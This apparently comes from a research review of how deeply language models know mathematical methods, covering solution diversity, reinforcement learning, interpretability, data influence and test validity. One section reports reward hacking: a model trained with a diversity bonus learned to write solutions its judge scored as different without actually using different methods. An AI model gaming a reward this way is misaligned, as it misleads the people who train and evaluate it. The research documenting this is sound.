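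Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, show why comparing the text of solutions often fails to reveal whether their methods differ. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ, because they restate the conditions, introduce the same symbols and present the answer in the same way. On a typical problem, about 61% of the words in a solution also appeared in other correct solutions. This shared text can hide a difference in method. Conversely, changing a few phrases, or writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make two solutions with the same method look further apart than two with different methods.

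They instead define two approaches as different if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three ways: the mathematical tools, how the solver sets up the problem, or the point of view, such as using coordinates rather than pure geometry. Seventeen people applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair. The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. GPT-5.2, prompted to count doubtful cases as the same approach, matched the final labels 85% of the time.

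The judge was much less reliable on some pairs than the average suggests. It disagreed with the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs they had labelled alike, but the overall figure implies that it matched the researchers' decision on only 6 of the other 16. These mismatches are not necessarily errors by the judge, since the annotators also disagreed on those pairs. Agreement between annotators was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Small differences between models in the number of methods are therefore hard to interpret, particularly in the areas where Yang and colleagues found the largest gaps and the most new methods.

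One problem that GPT-5.2 judged illustrates both the text that solutions share and the limits of counting methods. A triangle has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and a line from C to a point D on AB bisects the angle at C. The task is to find the length of CD. Six solutions by the small model Qwen3-8B-Base all first use the angle bisector theorem to show that AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then apply a ready-made formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. All six get CD = 4√10.

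None of the solutions takes the shortest route. The triangle has a right angle at B, because 9² + 12² = 15². CD is therefore the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 4 and 12, so CD² = 16 + 144 = 160 by Pythagoras. One solution says that the right angle is at B but never uses this, and two others wrongly put it at A. An examiner who counted methods would credit the model with three, but an examiner interested in the choice of method would notice that the model missed the best one every time.

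### What reinforcement learning does to the range

Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics, but it may also reduce the number of methods they use. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a model receives the same reward for repeating one correct method as for finding a second.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 150 problems from MATH that can be solved in at least three ways. They measured the number of methods one would expect to see in 16 correct solutions by the same model. Suppose that a model has produced *M* correct solutions and that *nᵢ* of them use method *i*. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

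expected number of methods = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

Each term is the chance that a method appears at least once among 16 correct solutions drawn at random. If 64 correct solutions are split equally between two methods, the expected number of methods in the sample is almost exactly 2. If 60 use one method and 4 the other, it is about 1.69. The measure falls when a method becomes rare, even if the model can still use it. Because the sample always contains 16 correct solutions, a model can't score higher just by solving problems more often.

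Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), from 15.2% to 27.8% on a single attempt at a separate set of competition problems. However, the expected number of methods fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A model with 7 billion parameters also became more accurate, while its expected number of methods fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The smaller model's drop appeared in three separate training runs and when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, so it is unlikely to be due to chance or the choice of judge.

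A narrower range of methods is not always worse, because a model that had learned to recognise the best method for each problem would also use fewer. The researchers did not measure whether the method that remained was the best, but their results suggest that variety is useful in practice. A small model's most common answer over 16 attempts at a problem was right 58% of the time when all the attempts used one method and 65% of the time when they were spread over four. This is probably because different methods tend to lead to different errors.

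A trained model might still be able to use the rarer methods when asked, but Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that continued training makes them increasingly inaccessible. Their evidence comes from prompting models to use particular strategies. Accuracy also eventually collapsed in their runs. They got better results by suggesting several strategies for each training problem and stopping any one from dominating. *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes a useful check for this kind of loss, comparing the methods that a model uses correctly before and after training. An examiner testing procedural knowledge should also ask the trained model for the missing methods by name.

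### Rewarding variety

If training narrows the range of methods, an obvious remedy is to reward variety as well as correctness. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with the same 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Expected methods in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 27.8% | 1.79 |
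| Also rewards different meanings, as measured by a program | 26.5% | 1.85 |
| Also rewards different wording | 28.2% | 1.52 |
| Also rewards different equations | 29.3% | 1.88 |
| Also rewards different methods, as judged by a model | 29.7% | 1.43 |

None of these rewards preserved the original range of methods. Two of them did slightly better than ordinary training, but the differences are within the variation between training runs. The rewards for wording and equations kept those features varied, but mostly by making solutions with the same method look different. About 81% of the increase in wording variety came from pairs of solutions that shared a method.

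The last row is the most surprising, because that training in principle rewarded using different methods. A separate model, Qwen3.5-35B, sorted the correct solutions to each problem by method. If *n* solutions shared a method, each earned a bonus of 1/√*n*. Eight solutions all using one method would earn a total of √8, or about 2.8, while eight split equally between two methods would earn 4. Yet the number of methods, as judged by GPT-5.2, fell further than it did without a bonus. Two other formulas for the bonus gave 1.49 and 1.50 methods.

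Before training, GPT-5.2 counted more methods than the Qwen judge did (2.30 against 2.03), but afterwards it counted fewer (1.43 against 1.66). Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would sort into different groups, without using different methods. This is a familiar risk when a measure becomes a target, so an examiner shouldn't score a model with the judge used to train it.

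Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, had more success with a similar idea. A larger model sorted the solutions by method, and correct solutions with rare methods had more influence on training than those with common ones. The researchers then compared the trained model with the original on 20 competition problems, checking by hand which human methods appeared in 32 attempts. The trained model found more of these methods on 4 problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the original found two.

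This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if training had made no difference, all four changes would be improvements one time in 16. The researchers also counted methods among the correct solutions that appeared in 32 attempts. A model that solves a hard problem more often has more chances to show a second method, so its coverage could rise just because its accuracy did. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of correct solutions.

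Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, also fixed that number. During training, they used no judge and gave extra weight to correct solutions that the model was unlikely to write. On 441 MATH problems, with eight correct solutions to each, their 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 2.68 methods per problem, compared with 2.31 for one trained on correctness alone. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50).

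It is less certain that the extra groups are all different methods. A solution can be unlikely because it is long or oddly worded, and the reward does not distinguish such solutions from those that use an unusual method. To count methods, Fu and colleagues grouped solutions by numerical representations of their meaning, the kind of measure that Lee and colleagues found unreliable for small differences. However, Fu and colleagues used human judgements to choose the threshold for grouping. On new pairs, people agreed with 88% of the matches it identified, and it found 84% of the pairs that people judged alike. They compared their model only with one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result shows that their reward reduces the narrowing, but not whether the trained model uses as many methods as it did before training.

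## What explanations and internal computation reveal

An examiner can also ask a model what each step of a method is for and when the method fails. Star's list of what it takes to understand a procedure includes both, and a student who answered well would probably know the method deeply. A language model's answer is weaker evidence, because its training text contains many correct explanations of standard methods and the model may be reproducing one.

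### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models define concepts with how well they use them. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then judged whether examples fitted the concept, wrote its own examples under set conditions, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit.

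The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For judging examples, the researchers report a failure rate of 0.55, but they scaled it so that guessing scores 1. The models actually misjudged about 28% of the examples. In the table below, the last column comes from a separate test in which each model wrote an example or a counterexample and later had to say which it was:

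| Model | Misjudged examples | Failed to write | Failed to edit | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o's results, but DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself and still failed about as many tasks.

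Their theory of why exams work for people applies equally to procedures. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

f in F and f = f* on every question in S together imply f = f* everywhere.

Teachers can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. But a model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, so it can answer all of the teacher's questions correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. A pupil who explains that dividing an equation by x can lose the solution x = 0 will probably remember to check for it, but an examiner has to test separately whether a model does.

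The failure rates are harder to interpret. The researchers use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they did not measure how well people do. Some tasks involved judging whether posts from an online advice forum showed a psychological bias, which can be difficult even for someone who knows the definition. Game theory was the only mathematical subject, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

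Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, looked for the same gap in mathematics. They translated a Chinese textbook of advanced algebra into English to reduce the risk of contamination. They then took multiple-choice exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors and asked it to describe the concept behind each one. Most of its descriptions were correct.

One exercise involved the rational root theorem. If a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a root p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For example, 3/2 is a root of 2x² − 5x + 3 = 0, where 3 divides the constant term 3 and 2 divides the leading coefficient 2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly, but it followed its usual reasoning and answered incorrectly when the exercise swapped the numerator and the denominator. A missing definition therefore did not cause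 most of these failures. The check covered only exercises that GPT-4o had failed, so it doesn't measure how often the model misapplies theorems it can state.

Gao and colleagues also had a model write quizzes about the textbook's concepts, and kept 1,110 of them. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74% correctly, but only 46% when it had to answer each quiz correctly with the options in four different orders. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence of shallow knowledge, but the scoring is as strict as Srivastava and colleagues' measure, and random errors alone could have lowered the score to 30%. The order of the options may well have affected the models, but that is a different weakness from being unable to apply a definition.

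A model's explanation can still help an examiner predict its answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help in this way, and reports that they do. For example, if a model explains that it always checks whether a divisor could be zero, an examiner would predict that it will find both solutions of (x − 2)(x + 1) = 5(x − 2).

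But a successful prediction does not show that the model found its answer in the way it described. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a separate computation, which may not use whatever produced the answer. The transcript looks the same whether or not it does, so researchers have to examine the computation itself.

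### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each produce a number called an activation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete calculations such as "226 − 68 =" without written working. To find which neurons mattered, they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a different calculation and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed.

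In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the right answers. Most of these responded to simple patterns. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers, to particular patterns of digits or to two equal numbers.

No single neuron determines the answer. Suppose that some neurons promote results between 150 and 180 and others promote results ending in 8. Both groups then promote 158, 168 and 178, so further neurons must make 158 the most likely of the three.

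The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on calculations with that pattern, and by less on other calculations. The model could still solve many of the affected calculations because several other patterns supported the same answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorisation. One such heuristic, a neuron that favours results between 150 and 180, is more like an entry in a table than like the heuristics Noah learned in Star's experiment, which concerned what to do and when.

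Their finding may depend on how the models tokenise numbers. Llama3-8B represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that column subtraction uses. The researchers note that models that tokenise each digit separately might work differently.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced in more detail how a model computed a single addition, and compared this with the explanation the model gave of its method. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. One neuron often has several unrelated functions, so they built a substitute for the model out of "features", which are easier to interpret. They then traced which features affected which others, and tested the result by changing features in the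 original model.

For 36 + 59, Claude worked out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit at the same time:

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

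Claude answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The combining stage works like a lookup table. Claude has memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, as many people have.

The researchers then asked Claude to answer the same question in one word and briefly explain how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced this answer, they found the same features as before. Claude's account is right about the last digit, since it did combine 6 and 9. But the computation they found has no carrying step, and the estimate of 92 supplies the information that a carry would.

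Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to make its predictions more accurate. Nothing in training ensures that Claude's explanation matches its computation. The explanation is good evidence that Claude can describe column addition, an ability worth testing, but not that it used column addition here.

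Narrow rules like these can apply widely. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict when an observation ended. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

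Claude can also use such a result as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally lead it to answer 9, but other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and Claude gives 27. A template would not be this flexible, so finding narrow rules inside a model is not enough to show that its knowledge of a method is superficial.

These results are selected successes. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

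### A general method or stored cases

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a more orderly method in three models, which represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that rises as it turns. The models add two numbers by combining their positions, much like adding hours by moving a hand round a clock. A position on the helix can record both a number's size and its remainder after division, such as whether it is odd or even. Some of the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found could be parts of such a system, so the two accounts may be partly compatible.

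Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested how widely the narrow rules apply. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

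This is good evidence that one mechanism produces the answers in all three formats, but it shows less clearly what went wrong in the failed attempts. The researchers copied activations from later layers, which may already contain the answer, so copying them could correct a mistake made much earlier, such as misreading a word problem. An examiner who finds that a model fails only on word problems still can't tell whether it misread the problem or miscalculated.

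Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised material from general mechanisms in a model's parameters. They measured how sharply the model's errors increase, on average over many texts, when its parameters change in a given direction. The average is high for directions that matter for many texts, because their effect is consistent, and low for directions that matter for only a few memorised texts.

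Removing the low-average directions from OLMo-2 7B made it recite much less of its training text. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but had little effect on its logical reasoning. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend on specialised parts of the model, although the researchers do not conclude that the model had memorised individual calculations. Another possible reason for the drop in arithmetic is that a small disturbance can change a digit and make the whole answer wrong.

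The carry in addition allows a more specific test, because a general column method has to keep track of it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied versions of Olmo-3-7B from three training stages. A simple classifier could identify the carries from the model's activations. If the model used this information as the column method does, changing a carry inside the model should change the answer in a predictable way.

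Dalton swapped the relevant part of the activations between pairs of additions, where one addition had a carry into a chosen column and the other did not. The swap should have changed only that column's digit in the answer. The best method achieved this in 1 of 64 pairs for the earliest version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one, and a simpler method never did. The experiments may have changed the wrong part of the model, so they don't rule out a column method. But they show that finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

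Written working had a clearer effect. When Dalton stopped the final version from using either the line that computed a carry or the line that applied it, the digit in that column changed more often than when he blocked two random lines. Blocking only the second line made little difference, probably because the model could still get the carry from the first. Blocking both lines also disrupted other digits, so losing the carry may not be the only cause of the changed digit.

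Claude explained its addition after giving the answer, but Olmo wrote its steps first and could use them to reach the answer. To judge which method a model used, an examiner should therefore give more weight to working written before the answer than to an explanation requested afterwards.

These studies all concern basic arithmetic, so they are of limited use for testing deep procedural knowledge. Addition works for any two numbers, so tracing how a model adds can't show whether it tracks the conditions under which a method works. A more relevant experiment would trace a model as it solves x(x + 1) = 5x, look for a feature that represents the possibility that x is zero, and test whether suppressing that feature makes the model omit the solution x = 0.

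### Which documents a model learned from

Researchers can study a model's training data instead of its internals. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the replies of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

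The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it and compare the results. This is far too expensive for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x, and f(θ) measures how likely the model is to give its reply. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases a quantity fastest. H describes the curvature of the model's overall training error as a function of the parameters, which determines how far the parameters would move if x counted for slightly more in training. A document has a high score if giving it more weight in training would make the reply more likely.

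The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with answer found | Reasoning questions with answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the researchers also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents. The absence of answers from the sample does not fully explain the low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to some of the steps in less influential documents.

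The models seem to have relied on documents about how to calculate a slope. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others too, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. The 100 most influential documents included some that gave the slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or code for it, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

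This is fairly strong evidence that the models had not memorised the answers to these questions. The main doubt is that Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training data. The models may have relied on rare documents outside it, although the researchers consider this unlikely for such simple problems. Their analysis also left out the later stage of training in which the models learned to follow instructions.

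Their use of "procedural knowledge" only partly matches Star's. They mean information about how to reach a solution, such as a formula, a program or a worked example. This is the same type of knowledge as Star's, but they did not measure its quality. A model that had stored the slope formula as a template with four gaps could apply it to any two points with different x-coordinates, and it would probably show the same pattern of influence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses "procedural" differently, to describe training on abstract data generated by algorithms.

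One of the influential documents was a short program that contained a condition as well as a method. It checked whether the two points had the same x-coordinate before calculating the slope, because the line would then be vertical and the formula would divide by zero. The study can't show whether the models learned this condition along with the formula. To find out, an examiner could ask them for the slope of the line through (3, 1) and (3, 7), then check whether the program influences that reply as much as it influenced the replies to ordinary slope questions.

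## Whether the scores measure depth

Few examiners can search a model's training data as Ruis and colleagues did, so most must judge its knowledge from its answers alone. A test has construct validity if its scores measure the quality its designers wanted to measure. Construct validity can be hard to establish in tests of people too, even for a single exercise on fractions.

### One exercise, six readings

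The exercise is the Fractions Task, which Star and Stylianides discuss and in which trainee teachers study a pupil's way of finding a fraction between two others. In part A they try it on other pairs, in part B they state a general rule, and in part C they decide whether it would be mathematically appropriate to teach it. The pupil's rule is correct. If a/b is less than c/d and all four numbers are positive, then

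a/b < (a + c)/(b + d) < c/d

Star and Stylianides list six views that researchers might take of what parts B and C test:

| View | Reason |
|---|---|
| Part B tests procedural knowledge | It is about a pupil's procedure |
| Part B tests procedural knowledge | A trainee may simply recall the rule |
| Part B tests conceptual knowledge | The trainee has to make sense of the pupil's work and generalise it |
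| Part C tests conceptual knowledge | The decision draws on a lot of related knowledge |
| Nobody can tell | Short written answers reveal too little, so interviews may be necessary |
| Nobody can tell | Researchers have not said clearly enough what the two terms mean |

Two of these views call part B procedural, but one refers to the type of knowledge and the other to its superficial quality.

The purpose of the exercise also affects the marking. One trainee's rule for finding a fraction between two fractions less than 1 was to add them. That fails for 1/2 and 2/3, whose sum is 7/6. The trainee wanted to teach the rule so that students would automatically add the fractions when they saw such a question, which is close to a definition of a template. Another trainee added the fractions and divided by two, which always gives a fraction in between. Star and Stylianides still count this as a difficulty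 in following the pupil's method, which was different.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the trainees had seen the pupil's rule before. For a language model, it is safer to assume the opposite, because the rule is well known in number theory and a model is trained on far more text than any person has read. Even specialists can mistake recall for discovery. According to AIChief, GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that it had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That mistake came to light because the solutions were in published papers. For an ordinary exercise, an examiner would need to know whether the training data contained something similar, and most developers do not release that data.

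Unusual follow-up questions make recall less likely. The pupil's rule needs positive denominators, so it can fail if someone writes 2/3 as (−2)/(−3). For 1/2 and (−2)/(−3) it gives (1 − 2)/(2 − 3) = 1, which is not between 1/2 and 2/3. A solver who notices this may have memorised the condition too, but fewer texts mention the condition than the rule. Each correct answer to such a question makes recall a less plausible explanation, provided the questions do not all depend on the same memorised fact.

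### Variants that become familiar

Test writers usually publish their variants so that other researchers can use them. Developers then train later models on web text that may include the variants, their answers and discussions of them. Huang and colleagues, for example, explain why the answer to the altered round-table problem is 1/36 and how a model wrongly arrived at 1/12. A model trained on that explanation may give 1/36 from memory. Its score on the published variants would rise even if it still misapplied familiar methods to new problems.

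OpenAI faced a similar difficulty in computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and models may have read about the older flaws during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore also gives results for flaws from the previous three months:

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
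| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The lower scores on recent flaws may be due to less exposure, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. The change between models is easier to interpret. Astra gained 21.5 points over its predecessor on the original set and 33.5 points on the recent one, so exposure to the older flaws cannot explain all of its improvement. However, it reached the maximum score on the original set, so it could not have gained more there. An examiner could make the same comparison in mathematics by testing an older and a newer model on published variants and on new ones of similar difficulty. If the newer model gained much more on the published variants, exposure would be the likely reason.

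A model cannot rely on remembered answers when a computer generates fresh items, but a developer can train it on thousands of items from the same generator, and it could then learn the generator's formula, as it could for the SIXTEEN problem. The formula might not help much with other problems, since the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on changed rules of arithmetic seldom got clearly better at a rule it had not practised. An examiner therefore needs to change the problems in new ways as well as change the numbers.

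The other common remedy is to keep test items private. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, off the web, but OpenAI paid for the set's creation and has had access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems held back (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). With so few problems the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped the model.

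To test a model that runs on a company's computers, an examiner has to send the company the questions, so private items do not stay entirely private. OpenAI lets some customers arrange for it to keep none of their data, which reduces this risk. Keeping the problems secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

### Faulty questions and different set-ups

Such mistakes can be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty members and graduate researchers. Most of the supposedly wrong answers they examined resulted from marking errors, incorrect reference solutions or unclear questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The experts also excluded some flawed questions, so the scores before and after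 do not cover exactly the same problems.

An error in the answer key would be especially damaging in a test of method-breaking variants, which are problems changed so that the usual method no longer works. If the test writer overlooks the effect of a change and enters the old method's answer as correct, a model that follows the old method gets full marks, while one that notices the change gets none. An examiner should therefore check some of the answers marked right, because checking only those marked wrong would not reveal that the first model's score was too high.

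The software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score as much as the questions do. It controls what the model can see, which tools it has and what it can keep from earlier steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, tested on unfamiliar interactive environments, scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its choice and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Its basic ability was the same in both cases. If an examiner tested two models, each with a different one of these harnesses, the difference in scores could easily look like a difference in depth.

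### Whether the scores agree

If the parts of the test all measure depth, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star could treat students' flexibility as a separate factor because they had several measures for each student. Researchers could do the same for language models by giving many models every part of the test under the same conditions.

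Across ten of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, from MetaMath-13B to o1-mini, accuracy on the original problems correlates at about 0.98 with accuracy on the method-breaking variants, so the two sets rank the models in nearly the same order. Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of ability among the models, and some may come from the variants being harder. Whatever the cause, accuracy on the variants adds little to a ranking of the models, and the kinds of error the models make on them are more informative.

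For the riddles, by contrast, the correlation between accuracy on the originals and accuracy on the altered versions, which remove the trick, is only about 0.1 across five models from Fascendini and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the originals and worst on the altered versions. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results show that the altered riddles can measure something that the originals do not.

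Three models appear in the riddle study, in the count of human methods and in the test with false statements:

| Model | Human methods found | Altered riddles correct | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 86.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 43.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.1% | 34.6% | 4.5% |

Claude came last in all three rankings, and Gemini came first in two. This is only weak evidence that the rankings agree, because the same model would come last in all three one time in nine even if they were unrelated. The researchers also used different settings: Fascendini and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, while Yang and colleagues mostly kept each company's defaults.

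Even a strong correlation across many models would not be enough, because models with greater general ability tend to do better on almost everything. A researcher can allow for this with a partial correlation. Let r_ab be the correlation between two of the test's scores, a and b, and let r_ag and r_bg be their correlations with general mathematical accuracy, g. The correlation that remains after allowing for g is

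(r_ab − r_ag × r_bg) / √((1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_bg²))

If the two scores correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.75 with general accuracy, their partial correlation controlling for general accuracy is 0.0375/0.4375, or about 0.09. General ability would then account for nearly all of the agreement between the scores.

Several models from one company may share training data and methods, so 40 models provide less evidence than 40 unrelated students. Two scores could both be valid even if they turned out to be unrelated. Knowing several methods and knowing where one of them fails are both part of deep procedural knowledge, but a model could acquire them separately. In that case, the examiner should report each score separately instead of a single level of depth.

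### Problems with no ready solution

Evidence from outside the test can help settle what its scores mean. If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it cannot have copied the whole solution from its training data. By late 2026, models had solved many such problems.

FrontierMath comes close to this standard. Its problems have known solutions that are not public. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest tier, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Because the models may look up mathematical papers, a high score does not mean they derived every step themselves.

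In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so at a typical moment the waves are much less concentrated than in the worst case. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), the proof uses a new auxiliary equation and covers every dimension.

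OpenAI's system had also just disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly a computer can solve certain logical problems. Most researchers believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have supported it.

A month later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. A linear-time algorithm finds one in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices, and one without random choices that was very nearly linear. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that closing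 this gap had been a major open problem for decades. He quotes the paper's statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra. The three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified its work.

These results rule out the view that language models only replay whole solutions, but they are consistent with a weaker version, in which a model combines many familiar techniques. In 2026, the second round of First Proof tested models on ten research problems set by mathematicians. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and trying well-worn techniques in new places. On one problem, a model carried out a strategy that its setters had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

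Finding a new use for a known technique can require deep procedural knowledge, because the solver has to recognise that the technique's conditions hold. But a solver with enough time can instead try dozens of techniques and keep whichever works. A finished proof contains the steps but often not the reasons for choosing them, which VanLehn and Brown called planning knowledge.

### Conditions in a proof and conditions in practice

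Some proofs do show that a system has respected an important condition. On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, but Valiant conjectured that no efficient method of the same general kind exists for the permanent.

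The condition involves number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. In these systems, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. Any correct proof must therefore contain a step that fails there. Aaronson explains that both proofs exclude these systems. A solver who overlooked the condition would be claiming to prove a false statement, much like someone who divides by x without checking that x is not zero.

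Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean rejects any use of a theorem whose conditions haven't been proved to hold. A system working with Lean can make many mistakes and correct them, so the finished proof doesn't show how reliably the model checks conditions by itself. However, OpenAI's system found its proof of local smoothing in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October and completed the Lean version a day later, so the main argument apparently came before the formal check.

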